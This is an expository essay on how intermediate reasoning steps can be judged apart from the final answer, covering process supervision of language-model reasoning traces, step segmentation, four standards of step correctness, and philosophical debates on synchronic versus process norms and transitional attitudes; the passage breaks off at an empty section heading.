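# Judging Intermediate Reasoning Steps Independently of the Final Answer

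## What a reasoning step is, and four ways to call one correct

A person solving a hard problem takes many steps before reaching an answer, and someone else can judge those steps one at a time. Teachers do this when they mark a pupil's working, and referees do it when they check a proof line by line. It is now also a technical problem in artificial intelligence, because language models write out long stretches of working and their developers want to know which parts are sound. Philosophers study a related question about what a thinker should believe, or provisionally accept, while still deliberating (Julia Staffel calls such provisional states transitional attitudes). They all face the question of whether a step can be right or wrong by itself, or only in light of the answer it leads to.

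### Traces, and two ways to supervise them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these models became mainstream after January 2025 and do much better than earlier ones on hard mathematics, coding and science. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the query (everything the model receives), the reasoning trace (the written working) and the answer. The trace is also called the "chain of thought". The last line of the working usually states the answer, so the boundary between trace and answer is slightly blurred. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count that line as the trace's final step.

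A prefix is the problem together with all the steps up to and including a given step. If *q* is the problem and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the steps, the prefix at step *t* is (*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

Developers can score or train such a model in two ways. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer, while process supervision judges each intermediate step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) contrasts rewarding each correct step with rewarding only the correct final answer. Outcome supervision is easy wherever a program can compare the answer with a key. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) saw no simple way to automate process supervision, so they had people label the steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems.

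The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost entirely with outcome supervision. Fixed rules rewarded the model for right answers and for output in the required format, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The reward did not depend on whether individual steps were sound. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting traces were hard to read and mixed languages, and the company added further training stages to address this.

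### One problem, four traces

A tank holds 240 litres. Someone draws off a quarter of it, then a third of what remains. How much is left? The answer is 120 litres. Here are four ways of getting there, or not quite:

- **Trace A:** "A quarter is 60, leaving 180. A third of that is 60, leaving 120."
- **Trace B:** "A quarter is 80, leaving 160. A third of that is 53.3, leaving 106.7."
- **Trace C:** "A quarter is 80, leaving 160. A third of that is 40, leaving 120."
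- **Trace D:** "A quarter is 80; no, 60, leaving 180. A third of that is 60, leaving 120."

Trace A has no errors. B has one error, and its later steps follow validly from it. C has two errors that cancel out, and D has an error that it later corrects. An outcome check passes A, C and D and fails B. Since B and C open with the same words, outcome supervision rewards "a quarter is 80" in C and penalizes it in B.

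### Where one step ends and the next begins

Judging a step requires first deciding where it starts and ends. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) call this non-trivial in *TRACES* and note that definitions of a step vary with the model, the task and the purpose of the research.

The simplest methods split the text by its formatting. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line. Others cut at blank lines, which *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls a commonly accepted default, while conceding that few people have tested it. *PDCR* (2026) lists other options: training a model to write "Step 1:" and "Step 2:", cutting at the ends of sentences, or cutting according to how confident the model is in its next word. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups the text into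 blocks of roughly equal length, regardless of content. *StepWiser* (2025) instead cuts by meaning. It instructs a language model to give each chunk a single objective and one unbroken line of logic, and to start a new chunk when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

Even a fixed rule for dividing traces produces very uneven steps. Belkhiter and colleagues split every trace at the same delimiter. One model with 14 billion parameters averaged 14 steps on grade-school word problems and 469 on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Another model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 40 steps on the same grade-school set. A statement such as "one step in twenty is wrong" therefore means little until its author explains how they divided the traces into steps.

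The choice can also change a verdict. The first sentence of trace B is wrong when judged as one step, but when it is split into single inferences, only the first ("a quarter is 80") is wrong, and the subtraction that follows ("leaving 160") is correct.

Trace D is a harder case. *ATTNPO* (2026) splits traces into steps at signal phrases. "First" and "Therefore" start a new step only after a blank line, but expressions of doubt such as "Wait" start one anywhere. If the "no" in "80; no, 60" counts as an expression of doubt, "a quarter is 80" becomes a separate, false step. A sentence-based rule keeps the error and its correction in one step, which ends with the right figure.

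How much the step boundaries matter depends on how the steps after an error are labelled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of isolated steps, with *y* = 1 if the prefix contains an error and *y* = 0 if it does not, so *y* can rise from one step to the next but never fall. If D's error and its correction sit inside one step, every prefix gets 0. If the correction comes in a later step, every prefix gets 1, even though the text is the same. The paper's reason for labelling prefixes is that later steps inherit an earlier error, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined. That is a fair description of B but not of D, where nothing after the correction depends on the 80.

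### Truth, validity, reasonableness, usefulness

Suppose the cutting is settled, with D cut at "no". "Correct" can still mean at least four things.

A step meets the standard of **truth** if what it says is so. To apply it, a judge needs the facts, which for the tank means the wording of the problem and some arithmetic. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a similar standard in its factuality score, which runs from one to five and requires every statement to be accurate and grounded in the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier's "groundedness" is narrower, since it checks a step only against the query and any documents supplied with it. How the solver reached the claim doesn't affect its truth, so "120 litres are left" is true even if the solver guessed it before doing any working.

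**Validity** is whether a step follows from what precedes it. The judge needs to see the earlier steps and understand what follows from them, but doesn't need to know whether they are true. Lee and Hockenmaier find a strict version in the literature, in which the earlier steps must entail the new one, and a lax version, in which the new step only has to avoid contradicting them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing validity mechanically where possible, such as by recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, rather than asking whether a step looks plausible.

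A step can follow correctly from earlier steps that are wrong. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps a checker needs to verify it. It distinguishes a native error, a fault in the step itself, from an accumulation error, a sound inference from a faulty premise. The second step of B is an accumulation error because 106.7 is the correct amount left if there was 160 before.

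*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) takes a different approach, using a logic solver to help score steps. It calls a step contradictory if adding it to the current state of the reasoning makes the whole unsatisfiable, and it tests later steps only against the accepted, non-contradictory ones. In the tank example, with ordinary arithmetic as background, "a quarter of 240 is 80" is contradictory and never enters the state. The step that gives 106.7 is then tested against the original problem, which it contradicts, so it fails here even though it passes under the earlier account.

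There is a logical reason to do something like this. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a judge who took B's whole prefix, including the arithmetic, as premises would have to accept "7 litres are left" as a valid next step. Excluding contradictory steps prevents this. Checking each step against only the few premises it actually uses also prevents it, and is closer to the usual meaning of "valid", since an argument with false premises can still be valid. In that sense B's second step is valid.

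**Reasonableness** is whether the step was a sensible move at that stage. A judge needs to know what information the solver had, what other moves were available, and something about how such problems are usually solved. "240 litres is 24,000 centilitres" would be a true and valid first step in the tank problem, but a pointless one. "Roughly half should be left, so try 120 and check it" doesn't follow from anything, but it's a decent thing to try.

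Lightman and colleagues included this standard in their labels alongside correctness. A step was labelled positive if it was both correct and reasonable, and negative if it failed on either count. The neutral label could be used for, among other things, a poor suggestion that was technically valid. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* formalizes a small part of the same idea. It classes a step as tautological if it depends on neither the premises nor the earlier reasoning. A valid step counts as novel only if it is not tautological, does not already follow from the accepted steps and does not merely restate a premise. A solver can check all these conditions without an answer key. But a novel step can still be unhelpful. For example, "More than 100 litres remain after the first draw" is valid and novel as an opening step but makes no progress towards a solution.

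Judges can also disagree about such things in good faith. Lee and Hockenmaier make this point about coherence, their term for whether earlier steps supply what a step presupposes. They cite a step stating that part of a thing is present in that thing, which was labeled necessary in one set of annotations and unnecessary in another.

**Usefulness**, unlike the other three criteria, is defined in terms of the final answer. A step is useful if it raises the chance of a right answer, so a judge needs either that answer or some way of recognising it. Lee and Hockenmaier, who call this utility, describe two readings. On one, a step is useful if it belongs to a known correct solution. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, "5 + 7 = 12" passes if some correct solution contains it. On the other, usefulness depends on the value of a prefix, which is the probability that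 a stated solver, continuing from there, reaches the right answer. A step's advantage is the change it makes to that value. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a similar measure, the rise in the model's own confidence in the correct answer, and rewards a step only when it raises that confidence above every earlier level.

The phrase "a stated solver" matters because the same step can affect different solvers' chances of success differently. Trace A's first step adds nothing for a solver who never gets such problems wrong, because the chance of success was already 1, but it may add a lot for an unreliable one. The "80" that opens B and C ruins the chances of a solver who trusts it and calculates correctly from there, but does little harm to one who habitually rechecks.

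Working definitions often mix the standards. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", defined as a step that either expresses incorrect information or has to be undone before the correct solution can be reached. The first criterion is truth and the second is close to usefulness. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow, which combines truth and validity. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has a language model sort the steps of traces that reach the right answer under five mutually exclusive labels. One label is for useful steps and another is for locally invalid ones, so a step that is both can receive only one of the two.

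Process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a trace, may also differ in what their scores measure. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some predict whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the partial trace will end in a right answer.

### Where the standards part

Here are the first two steps of each trace under the standards that do not mention the answer.

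| Step | Truth | Validity | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: "A quarter is 60, leaving 180" | True | Valid | Reasonable |
| A2: "A third of that is 60, leaving 120" | True | Valid | Reasonable |
| B1: "A quarter is 80, leaving 160" | False | Invalid | Right plan, careless figure |
| B2: "A third of that is 53.3, leaving 106.7" | Division right, conclusion false | Valid | Reasonable for someone who has not noticed the slip |
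| C1: "A quarter is 80, leaving 160" | False | Invalid | Right plan, careless figure |
| C2: "A third of that is 40, leaving 120" | Division wrong, conclusion true | Invalid | Right plan, careless figure |
| D1: "A quarter is 80" | False | Invalid | Right plan, careless figure |
| D2: "No, 60, leaving 180" | True | Follows from the problem, contradicts D1 | Reasonable |

B2 draws the correct inference but ends with a false statement about the tank, while C2 makes a faulty inference but ends with a true statement. A judge who checks only whether each step's conclusion is true will pass C2 and fail B2, and a judge who checks only the inference will do the reverse. In D2, validity and reasonableness conflict. Retracting a wrong figure is very sensible, but a checker that requires consistency with every earlier line will object to it.

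The entries for reasonableness are the most open to dispute. B1 can be called "careless" because the solver already had everything needed to get 60, but someone might say that the arithmetic slip was bad luck and the step was reasonable.

None of the entries required the number 120 as a premise, with one partial exception. The last step of a trace states the answer, so confirming that A2 or C2 is true means knowing the answer. A judge can check earlier steps without knowing it, for example by seeing that a quarter of 240 is not 80.

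Yet the people and programs that label steps have often been given more than the prefix. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answers to help them resolve their own misunderstandings, and Uesato and colleagues supplied a full reference solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows its judge the rest of the trace and tells it to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it. Judges may find it hard to apply a standard without knowing the answer, even when the standard doesn't mention the answer.

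Suppose a judge sees only the prefix up to a given step, without later steps, an answer key, or rollouts (completions sampled from that point to see where they end). Under which of the four standards can this judge give a verdict on the step, and which of those verdicts will still stand once the answer is known?

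## Norms for attitudes at a time and norms for extended deliberation

The norm "do not believe both p and not-p" applies to what someone believes at a single moment. If Ruth, an accountant adding up expenses, believes at noon both that the total is £4,310 and that it isn't, her beliefs at noon are enough to show that she has broken it. Suppose instead that she has only the first belief, but one of the figures looked odd to her. The norm "recheck a calculation you have reason to doubt" then applies, and her state of mind at any one moment can't show whether she complies, because that depends on what she does over the next few minutes.

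Philosophers disagree about whether norms for attitudes at a time or norms for extended deliberation are more basic. Their disagreement bears on whether someone judging an intermediate step should look at what the reasoner believed at that point and on what evidence, or at what she was doing and why.

### Three kinds of norm

An attitude is a mental state towards a claim, such as belief, a degree of confidence or suspended judgement. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a norm synchronic if it "tells you how things ought to be at a time". A process norm concerns how someone reasons over time. Na'aman (2020), in *Emotions and Process Rationality*, takes an example from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski: someone considering whether p should take into account only the evidence for and against p, and should conclude that p only if that evidence favours it sufficiently.

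Some norms span time without being about processes. The best known is Conditionalization, a rule for updating degrees of confidence. When someone learns E and nothing more, her new confidence in a hypothesis H should equal the confidence she previously had in H on the supposition that E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

Say Ruth is 10% confident that her column contains a typing error. She thinks a mismatch with the bank statement is 90% likely if there is an error and 10% likely if there isn't. When she finds a mismatch, her confidence in an error should rise to 50%, because a mismatch with an error (0.1 × 0.9) and a mismatch without one (0.9 × 0.1) were equally likely. The rule links her confidence before and after she finds the mismatch but puts no condition on how she gets from one to the other. Podgorski (2016) remarks in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that a suitable sequence of lightning strikes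 could change someone's confidence in just the way the rule requires.

In *The Function of Normative Process-Requirements*, Julian Fink (2012) defines processes more narrowly, as changes. Forming, revising and abandoning a belief are therefore processes, but retaining one is not, since a person can do that without changing.

The same demand can have a state version and a process version. Niko Kolodny, whose work Fink discusses, compares the two for a person who believes she ought to do something. The state version requires her to intend to do it while she holds that belief. The process version requires her, if she doesn't yet intend to do it, to form the intention on the basis of her belief. Kolodny prefers the process version because we call people rational or irrational partly for how they move from one state to another, and because he thinks only process requirements can guide a person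 who is deliberating. Fink agrees that a theory of rationality should take both points into account, but he denies that either proves there are process requirements. He argues that failing to do something can explain why a person is irrational even if rationality didn't require her to do it, and that state requirements can also guide deliberation.

### Hedden's time slices

Brian Hedden thinks that all the fundamental norms of rationality are synchronic. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. The past matters only through its effects on your present state of mind. He also argues that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should count for no more than your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

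An apparent problem with this view is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Yet a dozen people at a physics conference can each hold a different interpretation and all be rational. Hedden replies that the conference delegates may disagree only because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, they ought to agree, and Frank's beliefs ought to stay the same while his evidence does. Frank is at fault because, for most of the day, he holds beliefs that his evidence doesn't support.

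Podgorski objects that this reply relies on the controversial premise that a body of evidence permits only one rational set of attitudes. It also requires an account of evidence on which Frank's evidence stays the same while his opinions change. If evidence includes a person's beliefs, it changes whenever he changes his mind. If it includes only what he is currently experiencing, there is too little of it to support any view about quantum mechanics.

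The first of Hedden's two arguments for the time-slice view uses a thought experiment. A woman steps into a teletransporter in New York, which destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. The Los Angeles duplicate's present evidence is enough to work out what she ought to believe, without settling the disputed question of whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. But conditionalization ties the duplicate's confidence to the original woman's only if they are the same person, so Hedden concludes that it can't be a basic requirement.

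His second argument starts from the idea that being rational means thinking sensibly given your perspective on the world. Your perspective at a time consists of your mental state at that time, so what you ought to believe depends only on that state.

Reasoning takes time, which raises the question of how it fits into this view. *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), a chapter of Hedden's book *Reasons Without Persons*, answers that reasoning is a "self-help tool" for agents with limited minds. A theory of ideal rationality need not include norms for it, because a perfectly rational being would already have the right attitudes. On this view, Ruth adds up the column because her mind is too limited to know the total without working it out.

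### Podgorski's objection

Podgorski is willing to grant that what you ought to believe at each moment depends only on your state at that moment, but he denies that this is all rationality requires. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. A flying arrow moves over an interval, but Zeno concluded that it never moves because at any single instant it occupies just its own space, so there is no instant at which it moves. Similarly, someone can disobey a police officer who shouts "Don't move!" even though there is no single instant at which they disobey. Podgorski thinks some norms of rationality are like that order, in that someone can violate them over an interval without violating them at any instant. He can also keep Hedden's idea about perspectives by saying that how rationally someone behaves over an interval depends on her mental life during that interval.

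Podgorski offers two cases to show that judging attitudes only at a single moment leaves something out. In the first, Minnie, a habitual liar, promises to come to a party. Her promises are normally good evidence that she will stay away, but out of superstition she always keeps promises she makes on the thirteenth of the month, and today is the thirteenth. The host knows all this and begins to form a belief about whether she will come, but forgets the date at the exact moment the belief is complete. The remaining evidence suggests that Minnie won't come. Podgorski says it was still rational to form the belief that she will, since forming the other belief would have meant ignoring excellent evidence while it was still available.

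In the second case, one woman acquires some evidence and reasons her way to a conclusion. Another woman begins the same reasoning, but lightning strikes her halfway through and she forgets the evidence. Lightning also strikes a third woman, giving her the evidence and putting her brain into the state it would have been in halfway through the reasoning, which she then completes. The second woman's reasoning followed by the third's makes up the same sequence of snapshots as the first woman's, but only the first woman formed a belief in response to her evidence.

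Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing. The Minnie case does look open to a synchronic answer. The host's belief lacks support at the moment it is complete, but the host hasn't had a chance to notice and so deserves no criticism. The lightning case is harder to answer because it depends on what caused the belief, and a description of a person's attitudes at each moment can leave that out. Hedden does have a category for such cases, since he distinguishes what a person ought to believe from whether she believes it on the right basis, and treats the second as partly derived from the first. But he still needs to say what it is to hold a belief on the right basis, and it's difficult to see how he could do so without mentioning how the belief came about.

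### The argument from rational delay

Podgorski's *Rational Delay* (2017) presents a more general argument, which starts from the fact that thinking takes time. When a person gains a new reason to change her mind, there is always a gap before her attitudes have fully responded. For example, Ruth learns at noon that someone entered a £250 invoice twice. She does the subtraction, and forty seconds later she believes that the total is £4,060.

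A simple synchronic norm requires you to have an attitude whenever your reasons favour it. Ruth's reasons favour £4,060 from noon onwards, so she violates the norm for forty seconds. Thinking faster would shorten the violation but not eliminate it because, as Na'aman explains the argument, an attitude that responds to a reason must come after it. Only a creature whose attitudes changed at the same time as its reasons, without responding to them, could always comply. Podgorski thinks it perverse to hold people to such a creature's standard.

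The natural repair is to require a person whose reasons favour an attitude at one time to have it at some appropriate later time. But then the norm needs a time limit. If the limit is too short, people who think at an ordinary pace still violate the norm, and if it is too long, they can dawdle without violating it. The philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter suggests tying the limit to what is psychologically possible, but Podgorski argues that this won't be enough. If a falling shelf knocks Ruth unconscious at ten seconds past noon, she misses any deadline, and that doesn't make her irrational. Podgorski says that a norm that allowed for every such accident would no longer be informative.

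Podgorski's solution is to replace norms that directly govern states with norms for processes. These specify what to do in deliberation and set no deadline, but a slow response can still violate them, depending on why it is slow. Ruth violates them if she spends the forty seconds looking at her phone, but not if she spends them subtracting. He thinks that when rational people have orderly attitudes, it is because they reason properly.

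Na'aman is broadly sympathetic, but he isn't sure that every overlong delay comes from a faulty process, and he thinks process norms may be as hard to specify as deadlines. He also considers an objection to the argument's starting point, that a person might not have a reason until she can act on it, in which case there is no gap. He answers that people often have a reason before anyone could fairly expect them to have responded to it. That seems right about Ruth, who has read and understood the message.

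### Two replies, and what each side must accept

In a 2016 reply, Hedden concedes that Podgorski's general challenge might justify requirements on processes such as reasoning, but treats these requirements as derivative. A pattern of reasoning is rational only in so far as it tends to help the reasoner meet the synchronic requirements. On this view, Ruth should recheck the odd-looking figure because people who recheck such figures tend to end up with beliefs that fit their evidence.

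Another reply accepts that people breach synchronic norms while they are still revising their attitudes, because it treats rational requirements as ideals that no one could fully meet. Na'aman lists several philosophers who hold this view, including John Broome in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), and reports that Podgorski admits the argument from delay has little force against it. On this view, Ruth is less than perfectly rational for forty seconds but should not be blamed for it. The dispute is then about whether "rational" refers to an ideal or to a standard that a careful person can meet.

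Na'aman thinks the ideal view fails for emotions. A person who learned of a death and went straight to calm acceptance, without grieving, would not be more rational than the rest of us. He admits the view is more plausible for reasoning, where it's easier to imagine a better mind reaching the conclusion without working through the steps.

Fink gives an argument for process norms that is separate from the one from delay. He thinks we need such norms to grade people who are not fully rational. He imagines Jack and Jim, who both lack an intention that they ought to have. Jack is forming it and Jim is doing nothing. Under a requirement to have the intention, both men get the same mark, though Jack is moving in the right direction. Schneider (2021) replies that if there is a difference between the two men, requirements on states can explain it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017)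 argues for a different process norm, which requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans, though it also explores how a synchronic theory might account for this. For example, someone who has decided to spend May in Lisbon and never chooses a flight has gone wrong, even if she didn't have to choose one on any particular evening.

Jack's case most resembles a half-finished solution. Hedden works within standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If that includes elementary arithmetic, he has to accept that anyone who has just read the tank problem should already be certain that 120 litres are left. A solver who has correctly got as far as 180 therefore still violates the norm for attitudes at a time. To credit her for that step, Hedden has to turn to his derivative norm and say that working in this way tends to lead to well-supported beliefs.

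That norm concerns what a pattern of reasoning tends to produce, so a good step stays good even if this particular solution later goes wrong. The pattern should tend to produce attitudes that fit the evidence, though such attitudes are sometimes false. A judge can apply the norm without the final answer but needs to know how reasoning of that kind usually turns out.

Podgorski's view avoids these difficulties, but it has the odd implication that Ruth breaks no fundamental norm just by believing at noon both that the total is £4,310 and that it isn't. If careless thinking led her to these beliefs, her fault was the carelessness, and if a blow to the head caused them, she has done nothing wrong unless she fails to resolve the contradiction. Podgorski makes an exception for a single belief of the form "p and not-p", but Ruth has two separate beliefs. His example of a process norm also relies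 on evidence sufficiently favouring a claim, which is a relation that doesn't unfold over time. A judge of Ruth's reasoning would still have to know what her evidence supported.

Na'aman's position is weaker than Podgorski's. He holds that some fundamental norms concern processes and leaves open whether others concern states. This seems the most sensible view, since it lets us say both that Ruth's beliefs conflict at noon and that she was right to spend the next forty seconds subtracting.

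### Simon, Thorstad and verdicts that come apart

If there are norms of both kinds, a piece of reasoning can meet one and fail the other. People who study bounded rationality, or how agents with limited time, attention and computing power should think, have dealt with such cases for decades. Herbert Simon held that the subject should turn from substantive to procedural rationality. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) explains that theories of substantive rationality begin with questions about what we should believe, prefer or intend, while theories of procedural rationality begin with questions about how we should work that out.

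Simon also tied the rationality of behavior to the thinking that produces it, writing in 1976 that "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation." Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects to making the verdict on an action depend on the verdict on the deliberation behind it. His first example is a traveller who decides to book the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible method, because comparing every hotel in town would take all day. But she may pass over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and end up with a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. On Simon's definition, that booking is rational. Thorstad would say that she booked the wrong room, even though she was right to use that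 method.

Thorstad makes the same point about beliefs with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their quick method replaces "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00". Thorstad thinks both the method and the belief are faulty, but that the decision to use the quick method may not be. People who never trusted a quick method would make fewer mistakes but spend far too much time on easy questions. A sensible policy about when to stop and check will therefore allow some errors, including this one. If the rationality of a belief followed from the rationality of whatever produced it, a reasonable policy could not lead to a faulty belief.

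Thorstad calls his alternative level separation. It applies the relevant standard directly to each level and gives each its own verdict. The traveller's booking is rational if no other room had higher expected utility (roughly, the value of each possible result weighted by its probability). Her way of choosing is rational if no other way of choosing had higher expected utility. Here the time and effort of thinking count against a way of choosing, although they have no bearing on which room is best. Because the two assessments depend on different things, a verdict on an inquiry doesn't imply a verdict on the resulting belief, or vice versa.

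In *Inquiry under bounds* (2024), a series of blog posts about his book, Thorstad writes that he developed a theory of rational inquiry without arguing for any claim about which attitudes are rational. He thinks theorists have paid too much attention to irrational attitudes and too little to the procedures that produce them.

Level separation also removes a conflict that worries the philosopher Jane Friedman. According to Thorstad's 2021 paper *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Friedman treats ordinary norms of belief as norms of inquiry. One such norm is that you may believe a claim if your evidence clearly supports it, which she takes to mean that you may go ahead and form the belief. But a solver's evidence clearly supports many unhelpful claims, such as that 240 litres is 24,000 centilitres, and a norm of inquiry that requires the solver to get on with the problem would forbid stopping to form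 those beliefs. If the two levels are separate, there is no conflict, because the belief about centilitres would be well supported even though stopping to form it would waste time.

A careful inquiry that ends in a poorly supported belief is a good test of the view. Suppose money has gone missing from Ruth's firm. She spends a week on the accounts, interviews everyone who had access and keeps accurate notes. Her evidence leaves three people equally likely to have taken it, but she concludes that it was Paul, one of the three. Despite her good work, her belief is poorly supported, since the evidence makes it only one-third likely to be true. Simon's definition would be awkward to apply here, because the belief is the outcome of a good deal of appropriate deliberation. But someone could fairly reply that drawing the conclusion was the last step of the inquiry, and a bad one, so the inquiry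 as a whole was not careful. The example would then show only that good early steps don't guarantee a good final one.

A better test would have no bad final step. Suppose Ruth wants to know whether ten café receipts add up to more than a £100 limit. Very little depends on the answer, so she rounds each receipt to the nearest pound, gets £103, and concludes that they are over the limit. But every receipt happens to end in 60 pence, and the true total is £99. Her method was good enough for the purpose, and she followed it correctly to the end. Yet the ten figures she had read prove that her conclusion was wrong. Thorstad can say that her belief was faulty even though there was nothing wrong with her inquiry.

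Even this isn't quite decisive, because Ruth's careful estimate is itself evidence. Rounding errors usually cancel out, so an estimate of £103 gives her some reason to think the receipts are over £100. Whether her belief is poorly supported depends on whether her evidence includes everything that follows from the ten figures or only what she has worked out so far. Thorstad argues that people who learn of such mistakes withdraw the belief and don't defend it as rational. That is true, but people also give up reasonable beliefs when they learn something new. If Ruth saw the exact total and said she should never have believed the receipts were over £100, that would be better evidence that her belief was irrational.

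The opposite combination is easier to find. If Ruth adds the ten receipts exactly and then re-adds them eight times while a client waits on the phone, her belief about the total could hardly be better supported, but most of her inquiry is a waste of time.

In all these cases Ruth has finished and has a belief to assess. Halfway through the receipts she has only a running total, and her attitude to it is what Staffel calls transitional, meaning she relies on it without taking it to be the answer.

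## Judging a provisional conclusion while reasoning is unfinished

Suppose Ruth has added up five of her ten receipts and thinks that all ten will probably come to more than £100. Her view is what Staffel's *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019) calls a transitional attitude, which a person holds towards a possible answer to a question before she has finished working out how her evidence bears on it. A terminal attitude is one she adopts as the conclusion of that work, even if it doesn't settle the question. If the receipts were badly smudged, Ruth might study them as closely as she could and conclude that the chance of their exceeding £100 is one half. That attitude would be terminal because she doesn't expect to learn any more from them.

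An attitude is transitional or terminal in relation to a particular question. In one of Staffel's examples, a detective finds filtered Camel cigarette butts at a murder scene. Her suspect smokes Camels, but she has only seen him smoke unfiltered ones, so she becomes very confident that he didn't drop the butts. This attitude is terminal because she has finished thinking about who left them, even though she is still investigating the murder. Similarly, Ruth's running total is her finished answer to what the first five receipts come to, and only her view about all ten is transitional.

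Similarly, in the tank problem, "leaving 180" is a small conclusion, and the usual standards of justification apply to it. Staffel's theory adds a standard for the solver's changing view of how much water will be left at the end.

### How the two kinds of attitude differ

People usually keep a terminal attitude until they learn something relevant or begin to suspect their own reasoning, but a transitional attitude can change many times without any new information. Staffel describes Una, a logic student who has to say whether a formula is a tautology (true whatever the truth values of its parts) and already knows all the logic she needs. She starts out 50% confident that it is, becomes 80% confident when she writes out a truth table, and is nearly certain when she also constructs a proof.

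People also act on and assert terminal attitudes more readily than transitional ones. Someone who is still thinking will often say "I can't tell yet" even if she leans one way. She may have to rely on a transitional attitude if she runs out of time. In a second version of Una's case, the test ends before she finishes her proof, so she writes "tautology" based on her 80% confidence. People may also act on a transitional attitude when doing so risks little, as when a detective stops a suspect from destroying evidence before deciding whether he is guilty.

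Finally, people revise related beliefs in light of a terminal attitude but tend to keep a transitional one separate from their other beliefs. A half-finished sum won't change Ruth's opinion of the colleague who submitted the receipts.

Staffel presents these as typical differences and doesn't think there is a sharp line between the two kinds. She also points out that nobody can tell them apart from the evidence a person has considered. A less careful student might write out the same truth table, reach the same 80% and hand in her paper. That student's 80% is terminal, while Una's is transitional because her procedure includes a further check. A marker who saw only the truth table and the figure wouldn't know which standard to apply.

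In 2019 Staffel followed Friedman in holding that outright belief settles a question, so that only degrees of confidence and suspended judgement can be transitional. She may have changed her mind since, as her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2025 article called "Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?"

### Detective Fletcher's two first impressions

In Staffel's main example, Manny commits a murder and tries to frame Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. She then goes through the same evidence more carefully, notices that some of it doesn't fit together, and realizes that someone has framed Fred. Her confidence in his guilt drops to 2%.

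Most theories of justification ask what a person's total evidence supports and whether she holds her attitude because of that evidence. What her evidence supports doesn't depend on how long she has been thinking. Fletcher's evidence stayed the same, so on these theories it supported 2% from the start, and her 90% was never justified. Staffel thinks this verdict on the 90% is wrong, because Fletcher hadn't yet noticed anything odd and it would have been irrational for her to think Fred innocent.

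Staffel makes the point with a second version of the case in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* (2023). Fletcher takes the same first look and sees that the evidence seems to implicate Fred. But she reasons by counterinduction, inferring the opposite of what the evidence seems to support, so she starts at 2% confidence in his guilt. Careful review of the evidence would also lead her to 2%, but starting there is still a much worse response than starting at 90%.

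A judge who graded these first impressions by their agreement with Fletcher's eventual conclusion of 2% would rank them in the wrong order, because the 90% is 88 percentage points away and the 2% matches exactly. Grading them against the truth gives the same ranking. Fred is innocent, so the correct value is 0, and the squared error is 0.81 for the 90% and 0.0004 for the 2%. Grading them against what the total evidence supports doesn't change the ranking either, since that is also 2%.

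The two cases therefore show that agreement with the conclusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intermediate attitude to be rational, even when the conclusion is true and well supported. To see why the 2% is worse, a judge has to know what Fletcher had understood by then and how she got from there to her figure, because a brilliant detective who spotted the frame-up at a glance might also start at 2% and deserve praise for it.

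Agreement with later conclusions can still be evidence about someone's reasoning, despite these cases. Counterinduction is a bad strategy because first impressions are right more often than they are wrong. If Fletcher used it regularly, anyone who compared a few hundred of her early estimates with her later conclusions would notice that something was wrong. Staffel's example shows only that a single comparison isn't enough to judge a single step.

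It is also a problem for Broome and others who treat rational requirements as ideals. They can excuse Fletcher's 90%, but closeness to the ideal attitude can't explain why the 90% is better than the 2%, because the 2% is the ideal attitude. They would have to say that the 2% is the right attitude held for a bad reason, and explain why that is worse than holding the wrong attitude for an ordinary reason.

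### The three conditions

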